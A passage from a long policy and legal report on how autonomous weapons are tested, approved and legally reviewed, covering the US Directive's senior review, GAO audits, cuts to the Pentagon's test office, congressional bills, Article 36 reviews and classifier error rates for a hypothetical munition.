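The three people thus died because the drone failed in flight, not because its software misidentified them, so better recognition would not have saved them. A successful flight would also have been dangerous, since the drone would have blown up propane tanks at a petrol station with people around it. The men who chose the petrol station put civilians in danger before any software made a decision.

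It is arguable whether the drone was an autonomous weapon under the Directive's definition. If an operator chose one petrol station and the software could attack only the tanks there, those tanks seem to be a "specific target group", and the drone might count as semi-autonomous. If the software could attack any object on its list that it met on the way, the drone was clearly autonomous. It is unclear from the published descriptions which rule the code followed.

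Tom's Hardware reports that the city's defences now include about 240 miles of anti-drone netting, and that people have propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. If the sheets work, the drone's success rate from before August no longer applies. The sheets might also cause a drone to pick another object nearby, and nobody in the city can test for that beforehand.

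### What reports from combat leave out

War reports are hard to use for validating a weapon because they almost never include how many times it flew, a number that testers on a range know. Otherwise, combat should be the best place to validate a weapon, because the smoke, the jamming and the enemy are all real.

Suppose an army launches 1,000 autonomous munitions. Of these, 800 crash, lose their way or find nothing, 190 hit military vehicles and 10 hit civilian ones. The army releases 20 videos of successful strikes, and investigators on the other side document 8 of the 10 civilian cases. The videos alone show no mistakes in 20 strikes, while all the published cases together show 8 mistakes in 28, or 29%. The true error rate is 10 in 200 strikes, or 5%, and neither set of evidence includes the 800 munitions that hit no vehicle.

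Small samples make this worse. Even if Kokhanovskyy's unit had kept a perfect record and found that three of the ten drones hit a target, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate would run from about 7% to 65%. A commander could not tell from such a test whether to expect one hit or six from the next ten drones.

The people who supply the facts also have reasons to be selective. A manufacturer gains customers when the public hears that its drones killed soldiers or its interceptors stopped the enemy's newest weapon. Ukraine has an interest in publicising civilian deaths and the Western chips found in Russian drones. The claims may still be true, but these interests affect which events reach the public, so even a long list of reports is not a representative sample.

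Physical evidence is also a biased sample, because a weapon that works destroys itself, along with the computer that investigators could use to explain its choice of target. In Zaporizhzhia, the drones that survived largely intact were the ones that failed to explode. Investigators can read the software in them, but they learn about the attack that killed people only if the other drones carried the same version.

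Even a complete wreck may hold no record of what the weapon detected. If a munition hits a military truck, its classifier may have identified the truck, or it may have responded to a shadow beside it and hit the truck by luck. The two cases look the same from above, but only the first suggests that the weapon would identify a truck correctly on its next flight. Investigators would need the images and classifier scores from the last seconds to tell the cases apart, and a transmitter or a protected data recorder could preserve them.

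The Patriot inquiries succeeded because one alliance held nearly all the evidence. It had the crews, the radar operators' accounts, the software, the wreckage and the flight plans. In the recent cases, the evidence is split between the two sides. Ukraine has pieces of the Molniyas, while Russia knows what orders their operators gave, how many it launched and where the rest came down. Near Bakhmut, Ukrainians knew what they had programmed, but those who could have described the attack were Russian soldiers, some of whom were dead.

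## Who must approve an autonomous weapon before it is fielded?

In the United States, the Directive requires three senior officials to decide whether the evidence from trials is good enough to send an autonomous weapon to war. Except for a few exempt groups, every autonomous weapon needs their approval twice, once before formal development begins and again before troops get it. This review is in addition to the ordinary rules for buying weapons.

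### Which weapons need the review

The Department of Defense exempts four groups:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- human-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against objects such as missiles that arrive very fast or in great numbers
- human-supervised weapons that attack objects in order to defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
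- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

The invented munition fits none of the exempt groups, because it carries explosives, searches for targets and has no supervisor. The Phalanx gun belongs to the second group, supervised defensive weapons, and the Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, probably does too. A weapon in this group can therefore make fatal mistakes without having needed the three officials' approval, although it must still go through the testing and legal review that the Directive requires of every weapon it covers.

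The service that wants the weapon also submits it for review. Defence officials must record why a weapon is exempt, and a Pentagon working group can advise on whether it is, but only if the service asks. Whether a weapon is exempt depends on how the service intends to use it as well as on the hardware, so the same radar-seeking missile could need three signatures for one use and none for another.

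Regional commanders then have to keep to that plan. The Directive forbids them to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption unless the senior officials approve. For example, an army might buy the munition as a semi-autonomous weapon to attack particular vehicles an operator has selected. If a unit later changed the software so that the munition could search a whole valley, the unit would need the approval that the army didn't need when it bought the weapon.

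### What the officials must see

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking American military officer, take part in both approvals. The third official and the kind of evidence differ between the two.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Other approving official | Under secretary for research and engineering | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment |
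| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and tactics allow it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon in such conditions and shown that engineers can reprogramme it quickly |
| Failures | The design minimises their chance and consequences | Protections are in place, and somebody is monitoring changes in surroundings, data and use |
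| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Before development, the officials must also verify that the way the weapon selects targets and the way troops will use it together account for risks to "non-targets". This requirement bears most directly on the civilian truck, but the munition's classifier may not exist yet at that stage. The list for the fielding decision has no matching item. It covers these risks indirectly, by requiring tests that are realistic enough given the possible consequences of an unintended engagement.

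Neither list sets a numerical standard. If the army reported that the munition wrongly flagged 1 civilian vehicle in 2,000, in trials held mostly in open country, one set of officials could approve the munition and another could send it back, and both would have followed the Directive.

A working group supports the officials who approve these weapons. Its members come from the offices of the three under secretaries, the department's lawyers, its AI office, its operational test office and the Joint Staff. All members must be federal employees or serving members of the armed forces, which excludes both contractors with products to sell and outside scientists.

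The number of signatures can make the review look stronger than it is, because the officials do not run their own trials and all rely on the same test report. If three officials each had an even and independent chance of noticing a serious flaw, all three would miss it only 1 time in 8. But if the report omits tests in smoke, all three will probably miss the munition's failure in smoke. The quality of the review therefore depends on whoever produced and checked the report.

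### When the weapon changes

A variant of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the countermeasures it is likely to face differ substantially enough to put it outside what the officials approved. An approval for use in the desert would not cover a version of the munition meant for farmland. It is less clear whether a version with a classifier retrained for the same desert would need a new review, because the Directive does not define how large a change in an algorithm is "substantial".

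Smaller changes still require testing. After a weapon's first operational tests, its makers must use automated tools and simulation, where they can, to check that each change has left its critical safety features intact. The operational test office can order trials of any new "operating state" (a condition the system can be in). If a change affects how the weapon moves between these states, testers may have to retest the whole weapon. The service must also watch for changes in the battlefield that make old test results unreliable.

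These rules cover prototyping programmes as well as traditional decade-long ones, because the Directive defines fielding as putting a weapon into operational use by any route. It distinguishes fielding from tests, exercises and experiments, but does not address experiments carried out in combat, such as the reported Ukrainian trial near Bakhmut. A launch against a real enemy should still require review, even if it is called an experiment.

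### The waiver, and what Congress must be told

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Any of the four officials who take part in approvals may request a waiver. The Directive does not define "urgent military need" or put a time limit on the waiver.

The waiver removes only the two senior approvals and the checks that go with them. The separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality remain. Under the Directive, the army could not skip all trials of the munition by pleading urgency, but the three officials would no longer have to verify that the trials had been good enough.

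Congress has gradually required the Pentagon to disclose more about this process. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence secretary must notify the defence committees of any change to the Directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. A later law requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. The defence act for fiscal 2026 also requires that Congress be notified of any waiver. A committee can then ask what urgent need led to the waiver, but none of these laws gives it a veto.

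### Has any weapon been through it?

The review existed for years before there was any public sign of its use. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told a reporter that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger the review, or officials had waived it for any that did. Another possibility is that the services had classified their weapons as semi-autonomous or designed them to fit an exemption.

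Human Rights Watch reported that in January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to tell campaigners whether any weapon had gone through the review, saying he could not comment on individual systems. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had still not publicly confirmed by March 2026 whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

A long record without reviews could mean that the rule works, because services avoid proposing weapons that would need approval, but it could equally mean that the rule has had no effect. Outsiders cannot tell which without knowing how many weapons the services considered, how they classified them and how often officials refused approval. The annual reports to Congress may contain some of this information.

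### What auditors found inside AI projects

On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of 10 officials about 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The projects included weapons and tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions, so the answers cover more than autonomous weapons.

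| What the officials reported | Number out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Their team had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment | 6 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets | 4 |
| They did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment | 3 |

The six who had identified risks had at least looked for them, while the other four may have safe projects or may not have searched hard, so the six are not necessarily the most worrying. The three who did not know about monitoring are a clearer problem, because the Directive requires a monitoring regime before anyone fields an autonomous weapon. Some of the projects were at an early stage, though, so their managers may have had time to arrange one.

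The audit is good evidence that such gaps exist, but ten answers are also too few to give more than a vague idea of how common they are across 300 projects.

The tenets come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that the memo was not a department instruction, and most of the projects had taken at least first steps to follow it. For autonomous weapons, however, the Directive requires the AI to be consistent with the department's ethical principles and its plan for putting responsible AI into practice, and officials must verify this at both approvals.

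As of April 2026, 29 of that plan's 64 efforts were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The division in charge of responsible AI had filled 3 of its 10 authorised posts by February. Its working council, where different parts of the department compare their methods, stopped meeting in late 2024 and resumed in August 2025. Staff told GAO that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had got in the way.

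Officials in four parts of the department told GAO they had met problems during the gap that more collaboration could have eased. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026) mentions uneven readings of the responsible-AI guidance as one problem the council could resolve. For example, one service might require a munition's logs to record every classifier score, while another, reading the same guidance, might ask only for a written description of the software.

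GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a formal charter and address the vacancies. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October, a GAO representative told NPR. Officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the posts while the AI office was being reorganised.

That reorganisation placed the AI office under the under secretary for research and engineering, who also approves autonomous weapons before development. The office had reported directly to the deputy secretary until a memo of 14 August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. It keeps its seat on the working group, but its representative now works in the organisation of one of the officials the group advises.

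### The cuts to the test office

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) runs the office that independently judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions. For weapons on its oversight list, the office approves operational test plans and evaluates whether the results give enough confidence in the weapons.

In May 2025, defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days. His memo projected savings of $300 million a year. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), drawing on a GAO audit published on 30 June 2026, reports that staffing had climbed back to 45 posts by September.

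The oversight list shrank as well, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some had finished testing, some had been cancelled or merged, and for others the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary. Even with a third of the programmes gone, the workload per civilian post rose from about two programmes to nearly four. (This is a rough measure, because the posts include administrative staff and leave out military officers.)

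GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concluded that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee those 173 programmes. The staff who assess individual weapons told the auditors that they now had more weapons to cover, some in fields they did not know. They saw a growing risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) notes that gaps had appeared in electronic warfare expertise. This expertise matters for autonomous weapons because a main reason for buying them is that they keep working when the enemy jams their radio links. The reorganisation also abolished the directorate that dealt with emerging technologies, while new units for cyber and space gained staff faster than most of the office.

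GAO found no weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office missed because of the cuts. This is only mildly reassuring, because an office with fewer specialists will document fewer faults whether or not more exist, and troops may use a weapon for months before anyone notices a fault that a test would have shown.

A programme dropped from the list must still be tested, because the Directive requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons whatever their oversight status. The service buying the weapon must do this testing, but nobody outside that service assesses the weapon. This weakness is greatest in the "middle tier" of acquisition, a route for fielding new equipment quickly. As of February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of about 110 active middle-tier efforts, and its staff warned that services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests.

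The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office further, reducing its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In a letter to Hegseth published in August by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of Congress called the reorganisation "costly and reckless". Congress had ordered a report on the reorganisation's effects within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act, but the office had not delivered one by May. In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, DOT&E promises a study of how the reductions have affected the test workforce and states that measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems requires expertise in software integration and data analytics.

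### The push for speed

The cuts are part of a wider policy of accepting more risk in exchange for faster delivery. In a speech in November 2025, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." By "operational risk" he meant the danger to troops who lack the weapons they need. That is almost the opposite of Scharre's use of the term, which refers to the harm a fielded weapon might do by failing.

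In a January 2026 memo, the Pentagon said it would become an "AI-first" fighting force. At SpaceX that month, Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment". Critics could reasonably ask whether this weakened the rule that commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement.

It did not remove the rule. In late March the Congressional Research Service still described the 2023 Directive as current policy, and the secretary would have to notify Congress of any change. But the Directive sets no figures, so if the secretary tells an official that delay is the greater danger, that official may accept 30 test flights where a predecessor would have wanted 300.

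The same pressure is now shaping the organisations that will buy and test these weapons. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo that created Project Agincourt and directed the department to prepare for a new autonomous warfare command by 1 October 2027. According to a summary in the National Law Review, a small Pentagon office for unmanned systems will plan the command, recommend investments and try out a buying process that brings operators, developers and manufacturers together for rapid testing and fielding. The day after Hegseth signed the memo, the army issued guidance to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and other systems by fiscal 2028.

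Ding recommended bringing operators in early. According to the summary, the unmanned-systems office is the office to watch for developmental testing, and a joint task force for autonomous warfare is to handle operational testing, training and deployment. The drawback is that an organisation responsible for getting weapons into use would produce much of the evidence on whether they are ready. The three approving officials would still have to sign, but they would have fewer outsiders to tell them what the trials had left out.

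### A supplier that set its own limit

A different sort of check appeared in 2026, in a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. The Congressional Research Service has published a separate analysis of the issues the dispute raises for Congress.

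"Any lawful purpose" is a broad phrase here, because American policy subjects autonomous weapons to review rather than prohibiting them. A developer may know better than the reviewers how its model fails, so its refusal can be informative. But it binds only that developer, and the Pentagon can turn to a competitor that sets no such limit. The refusal also applies to the whole class of weapons, whereas the review is supposed to distinguish a munition that targets radars in an empty desert from one that targets trucks in a town.

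### Proposals in Congress

The Directive is a department policy, which the department can rewrite as long as it tells Congress. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included a version of the Directive's review in the draft defence bill for fiscal 2027, which would make that review a legal requirement. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft encourages the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. It would also require that people can supervise and stop these systems, and that the systems record how they selected targets and have a fail-safe for returning to manual control. It would forbid using AI for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon and set up a repository of failures and near misses.

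The committee's language largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced, although the two texts may differ in detail. The bill is stricter than the Directive in several ways. The first review would come before prototyping, and the weapon would have to go through the process again when its verification expired after three years. Repeating the process would suit the invented munition, because its original test results become less reliable as its software and its enemies change.

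It is looser in other ways. The under secretary for research and engineering would be the only official to verify weapons before development, and would only have to consult the vice chairman before fielding. The under secretary for policy, who has no development programme to defend, would no longer take part in either decision. The exemption for supervised weapons that intercept fast or massed attacks would no longer be limited to defending bases and vehicles or ships with people aboard.

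Under the bill, a weapon that nobody continuously monitors could also be exempted from the requirements if the defence secretary reviewed it and found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives for the same use. The secretary would have to notify the defence committees, and any of them could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days, which would give Congress something close to a veto. The secretary's comparison would depend on failure rates that testers find hard to obtain.

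Senator Adam Schiff's rival bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would keep three officials in the review before development. It would also require the department to identify a commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. Its most consequential clause would bar an uncrewed weapon that loses its communications link from selecting and attacking individual targets, groups or types of target that an operator had not previously selected.

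The wording matters a great deal for the munition because its operator selected a type of target, mobile radar vehicles, but no individual vehicle. If selecting the type is enough, the munition may fly out of contact and attack whatever its classifier flags, and the clause would not have protected the truck. If the operator must have selected the individual vehicle or group, the clause forbids the weapon from working the way it does. Congress would have to decide which it meant, and an army that expects heavy jamming would push hard for the first reading.

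Other senators proposed their own bills, including one from Kirsten Gillibrand that would ban the use of AI in nuclear targeting. The Senate draft would also create a robotics command with authority over operational testing. In October the National Law Review noted that only the Senate's version contained this provision and that it was uncertain whether the final act would include it.

### Britain's starting point

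Britain's main policy is JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's rules for dependable AI. The ministry has also appointed Responsible AI Senior Officers. Their report, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), covers progress since 2024 and the move from policy to practice.

The American Directive defines its scope by what the operator does, so it covers even a Harpy-type munition with a simple radar seeker. The British policy is based on the technology and covers AI across defence, including software that never fires anything, such as the advisory targeting software that the Directive leaves out. However, a weapon with simple fixed rules could fall outside the British policy and still attack the wrong radar. The British officers' report is public, whereas the Pentagon's annual report on autonomous weapons goes to congressional committees.

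### Delay and haste

The case against long reviews starts with the soldiers who must fight without a weapon while it awaits approval. Crews may die in attacks that an autonomous munition could have made without them. GAO found in June 2025 that 79 major American weapon programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from 10 years for a similar group in 2019. In Ukraine, by contrast, drones and the defences against them change constantly. A munition that waits two years for approval may arrive with a classifier trained on vehicles that the enemy has since repainted, and with test results that no longer reflect conditions in the war.

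That argument is a serious one about the acquisition system as a whole, but it is much weaker against the Directive's senior review. Nobody has published figures on how long the review takes, and if no weapon had been required to undergo it by 2019, the review cannot be the reason programmes were slow then. The 12-year average also covers major programmes of every kind, most of which do not involve autonomous targeting.

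Testing is more closely connected with delay. According to GAO, programmes often blame problems found in testing when they cannot deliver faster. But if a trial shows that the munition dives on trucks, the fault is what causes the months of repair work, and if the trial were cancelled, soldiers and civilians would discover the fault instead. Testing does waste time when testers arrive too late to influence the design, or when they repeat work without learning anything new.

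Those problems can be addressed without removing the testers. In December 2025 GAO compared the Pentagon's policies with the methods of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that GAO recommended involving testers earlier, testing in repeated cycles and collecting users' opinions throughout. The department accepted seven of the thirteen recommendations in full and five in part. The navy rejected one about building users' views into test plans because it thought existing policy already covered this.

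The case against haste rests on incentives. The manufacturer wants a sale, the service wants its weapon and, under the present policy, the secretary wants it soon. Even if all of them are honest, weak evidence can get through if they stop asking questions a little early. DOT&E was the office with the standing to keep asking, and its deputy directors used to hold a rank roughly equal to that of a two-star general when they argued with the services. The reorganisation abolished those posts and gave their duties to more junior staff.

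Lawyers, the policy under secretary and congressional committees examine these weapons, as does the test office, but nearly all of them rely on test results produced by others. Cutting the office leaves the same approvals required but weakens the evidence behind them, which looks like a poor way to save time.

The Directive already lets the services update a weapon without a new senior review if the changes stay within the scope of an earlier approval. If an army tested the munition over several landscapes and against several kinds of decoy, and sought approval for all of them, it could later retrain the classifier for any of those conditions and repeat only the tests that the change affected. The first application would take longer and need more testers.

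## Can a legal review clear a weapon whose behaviour is uncertain?

A legal review can clear a weapon whose behaviour is uncertain for uses narrow enough for the test evidence to cover. Autonomous weapons are harder to review than rifles or bombs because the reviewer also has to judge software that will pick targets when no soldier is there to do it.

### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". If the weapon would be prohibited in only some circumstances, the state can lawfully use it, but only in the others. The duty begins when a state studies or develops a weapon and also applies when it buys one, so a government that imports the invented munition still has to make its own determination.

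The reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use, so a rifle is not unlawful just because a soldier could shoot a civilian with it. The result of the review can therefore depend heavily on how the army describes that use. A lawyer who is told the weapon will attack "radar vehicles in empty desert" may reach a different answer from one who is told "radar vehicles anywhere".

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel and India have not. American lawyers have nevertheless reviewed new weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, three years before the Protocol existed (Wood and Hamilton 2026, *Winning by the Rules*). They assess whether a weapon could be used lawfully, and senior officials' policy approval is a separate step.

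Article 36 does not specify who should do the review or how. It also does not require states to publish anything, and few do. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) cites review rules or guidance from Australia, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Switzerland and the US military services. He was looking for definitions of "weapon", so he may have left some countries out. These documents mostly explain procedure. States normally keep their conclusions about particular weapons secret, so two states could buy the same munition and reach opposite conclusions without outsiders knowing.

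Australian and Danish guidance defines a weapon system to include the delivery equipment the weapon needs, whereas the US Navy and Air Force definitions exclude launch and delivery platforms. The difference hardly affects the invented munition, which is a single flying object. But it matters when a reusable drone carries ordinary missiles and the drone's computer selects the targets. A lawyer who reviewed only the missiles would miss the targeting software, which most needs review.

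### What the soldier used to do

A lawyer reviewing a rifle checks that its bullets do not break a specific rule, such as the ban on bullets that expand in the body, and that a soldier can aim it. The soldier has to distinguish military targets from civilians, hold fire if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, and take precautions to reduce that harm.

The munition's operator cannot do all this at the moment of attack, so the lawyer has to ask whether the software, used within stated limits, lets a commander meet those duties from the launch site. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that the answer depends on whether the stored description of the target fits the legal definition of a military objective, whether the sensor detects the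 features in that description, whether the software responds to them correctly, and whether the weapon then hits the object it selected.

The ICRC also wants the weapon to be understandable, predictable and explainable to the reviewer, and compares using a weapon that lacks these qualities to firing blind. But a weapon can be predictable without being explainable. Engineers may know from thousands of suitable pictures how often the classifier flags trucks, even if they can't explain why it flagged a particular one. Armies already use weapons whose accuracy they can describe only with probabilities, such as artillery shells. However, shells scatter around a point that a person chose, while the munition can mistakenly strike any vehicle in its search area, so a lawyer has good reason to demand stronger evidence about the munition.

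The lawyer may not be able to judge that evidence. An accurate test report could show that 98% of the classifier's flags were right in the trial. A lawyer who did not know to ask how common targets were in that trial might then clear the munition for the valley, where targets are rarer and only 32% of flags would be right.

### How sure is sure enough?

The law does not set a maximum error rate. Sari compares national positions on how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Norway's manual requires that the target be more likely lawful than not. France and Spain ask for "reasonable certainty". Britain gives the target the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial", and the United States requires an honest belief that rests on more than "mere speculation". An older commentary published by the ICRC calls for attackers to seek more information even if their doubt is slight,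 a standard many specialists reject as unrealistic in war.

These standards concern a person's judgement about one target, but a lawyer could use them as a rough guide when judging a classifier. A flag that is right 32% of the time fails the Norwegian standard. Engineers would have to cut the classifier's false-flag rate from 2% to just under 1% for a flag in the valley to be right more often than not. Even then, nearly half of the attacks would hit the wrong vehicle, and few people would call that reasonable certainty.

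Sari prefers a sliding standard that depends on the military value of the attack and the danger of a mistake. This suits a commander looking at one target, but it is little help to a reviewer, who has to write down a rule before anyone knows what the targets will be.

### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of the Protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its target is a military objective. Sari divides this duty into four parts: gathering information, assessing how reliable it is, deciding whether the object is legally a military objective, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one assessed. He calls the last part individuation.

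In an ordinary planned air strike, analysts collect pictures of a building, other specialists check the intelligence, and a headquarters decides that the building is a lawful target. This may happen weeks before the attack, so the crew still has to confirm just before firing that it is looking at the right building.

Sari describes two configurations, based on real Israeli weapons, to show how an autonomous weapon changes this. In the first, modelled on the Harpy, people decide before launch that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and store their signals in a library. The weapon detects a signal, compares it with the library and attacks the source. The Harpy's makers say it aborts the attack if the radar stops transmitting. The weapon thus confirms its target by the same feature that made the target lawful, a hostile radar signal.

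The second is modelled on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb that recognises targets with a camera and learned software. In standard use, a person assigns each bomb its target. Sari supposes a wider use in which the weapon searches an area for several types of target, ranks what it finds and chooses what to attack. The software recognises shapes and textures that usually go with a military vehicle, so its identifications are only as reliable as that association. If the weapon also changed its own criteria for recognising an air-defence vehicle, it would come close to making the legal decision itself.

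The invented munition is like the Harpy in that its operator chose a single type of target, but its classifier relies on appearance, like the SPICE-250's.

Since nobody can confirm a particular target before the weapon has found one, Sari concludes that nobody can fully discharge the duty at launch. He applies the same reasoning to proportionality, because nobody can weigh the harm around a target without knowing where it is. He sees three ways to comply after launch:

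- The weapon can send what it sees to a person, who decides. This slows the attack and needs a working radio link.
- The software can weigh civilian harm against military advantage, which there is near-universal agreement that current systems cannot do well enough.
- The weapon can break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This demands less of the software but makes the weapon much less useful, and it is difficult to avoid every civilian object.

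Only the third is realistic for the munition, which flies out of radio contact. It could be programmed not to dive if it detected a person or another vehicle near its target. That would still not protect the truck's driver if the roof hid him from the camera.

### Sari's dispute with the ICRC

The ICRC argues that only people can make the legal decisions. Since nobody intervenes after launch, the user must make sure beforehand that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, throughout the search area and for as long as the weapon is active.

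Sari objects that people cannot make this assessment at launch, because there is no particular object to assess yet. He argues that if only people may make the assessment, no autonomous weapon can be lawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not. Sari holds that a machine may carry out all four parts of verification if it can do so reliably enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians. He adds that if people could feasibly verify the target with more confidence, the duty to do everything feasible requires them to take part, other things being equal.

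His objection is strong for the valley, where trucks and radar vehicles share the roads, but weaker if the search area is a stretch of sea that contains only enemy warships. The commander has then assessed every object the weapon could attack, so it hardly matters which ship the weapon finds first. The ICRC demands tight limits to try to make more attacks resemble the one at sea.

Sari suggests that software can respect the legal rules on doubt by holding fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level. This solution depends on showing that the machine is reliable enough, which testers find hardest, and it works only if the confidence score matches how often the software is right. A rule to hold fire below 80% confidence would have prevented few of the mistakes made by the US Air Force's missile-recognition program, which was usually wrong but 90% confident. A reviewer should therefore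 ask for data comparing the classifier's confidence with its actual accuracy in the places where the army plans to use it.

### Reviewing the munition

Suppose the army asks its lawyers to clear the munition to spend 30 minutes without a radio link, searching any area for mobile radar vehicles. The lawyers first check the specific prohibitions. The warhead is an ordinary explosive, so it doesn't violate the rules on chemical, biological or blinding weapons, and it causes no more suffering than other explosives of its size.

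Next the lawyers ask whether the munition is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. The answer depends on where the army expects to use it. In the valley, where most attacks would hit the wrong vehicle, they cannot approve it. In a desert with no civilian traffic, there are no civilian trucks for the same classifier to mistake for a radar vehicle.

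Between those extremes, the lawyers need numbers. Suppose engineers improve the classifier until it wrongly flags only 1 civilian vehicle in 2,000, and the munition passes 2 civilian vehicles a minute. In 30 minutes it passes 60, with about a 3% chance of flagging at least one. In 10 minutes it passes 20, and the chance falls to about 1%. (This assumes that the errors are independent and that the munition does not find a radar vehicle first.) The time limit therefore reduces the risk to civilians, and the lawyers can calculate by how much if the army can estimate the traffic. They still have to decide whether 1% is acceptable. The ICRC would reject the calculation, because it wants states to use such weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

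The lawyers might end with these conditions:

| Condition | Reason | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only listed models of radar vehicle | These are military by nature, so their legal status is unlikely to change during the flight | The classifier, as far as it works |
| Search only where recent reconnaissance has found almost no civilian traffic | The munition has fewer vehicles to mistake for targets | The commander |
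| Search for no more than 10 minutes | The munition passes fewer vehicles, and the situation has less time to change | A monitoring program on board |
| Disarm if the search finds nothing | Nobody can call the munition back | The fuse, with a backup |
| Launch only in daylight and clear weather | Testers have little evidence about other conditions | The commander |

The second condition is the most important and the hardest to enforce. The munition can measure its own position and flight time, but it cannot detect whether the reconnaissance is out of date, as it would be if a convoy of refugees entered the area five minutes after launch.

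Approval also does not settle whether a particular launch is lawful. If the army has a drone with a working radio link that could confirm the vehicle at acceptable risk, the commander may have to use it instead. But a strike on a truck does not by itself prove that the commander broke the duty to verify. The states that negotiated the Protocol rejected an absolute duty to identify targets correctly and required attackers to do what is feasible.

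Lawyers and engineers can work through such questions with *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), a manual that UNIDIR published in June 2026. It describes possible uses of autonomous weapons in wars between states and in civil wars. According to UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy*, it contains 43 scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, each with a detailed list of legal questions. States can use the scenarios to train legal advisers, test their rules of engagement or support a weapons review.

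Persi Paoli and colleagues deliberately draw no legal conclusions. Earlier UNIDIR research had found that many disagreements about autonomous weapons come from older disagreements about the law of war, but that states were still interested in practical measures for complying with it. An exercise on the munition might prompt a lawyer to ask how many civilian vehicles it will pass, which Article 36 does not mention. Reconnaissance and testing would still have to provide the answer.

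### When a change needs a new review

The ICRC says a state must review a weapon again if a modification alters its function or effects. For an autonomous weapon, this includes any change in how it selects or attacks targets. A new battery of the same weight and power would not need a review, but a retrained classifier probably would, because the classifier selects the targets.

Applied strictly, that rule could require a new review every few weeks. Wood and Hamilton point out that testing a learned model can take longer than producing the next one. If the supplier releases a version every two weeks and testing takes eight, the lawyers will receive the results for the first version when the fifth arrives, and they cannot assume that the fifth behaves the same way.

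One solution is for the lawyers to approve a fixed set of tests along with the weapon. Each retrained classifier would have to pass them on recorded pictures that its developers had never seen. A new legal review would follow if it failed, or if the army wanted to add a type of target or a new kind of terrain. This would save time on routine updates, but the tests would need regular additions as the enemy found new ways to deceive the camera.

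Lundgren and Wood object to weapons that rewrite their own rules because a munition that kept learning in flight would leave no time to test and review the changes. The ICRC considers such weapons likely to be indiscriminate by nature if learning can change how they apply force after an attack has begun. These objections apply much less to software that only learns to steer better in a crosswind, as long as the change does not affect what the munition attacks. The army could also let munitions or other aircraft collect pictures in flight, then retrain the classifier at base, where testers could examine it before the next launch.

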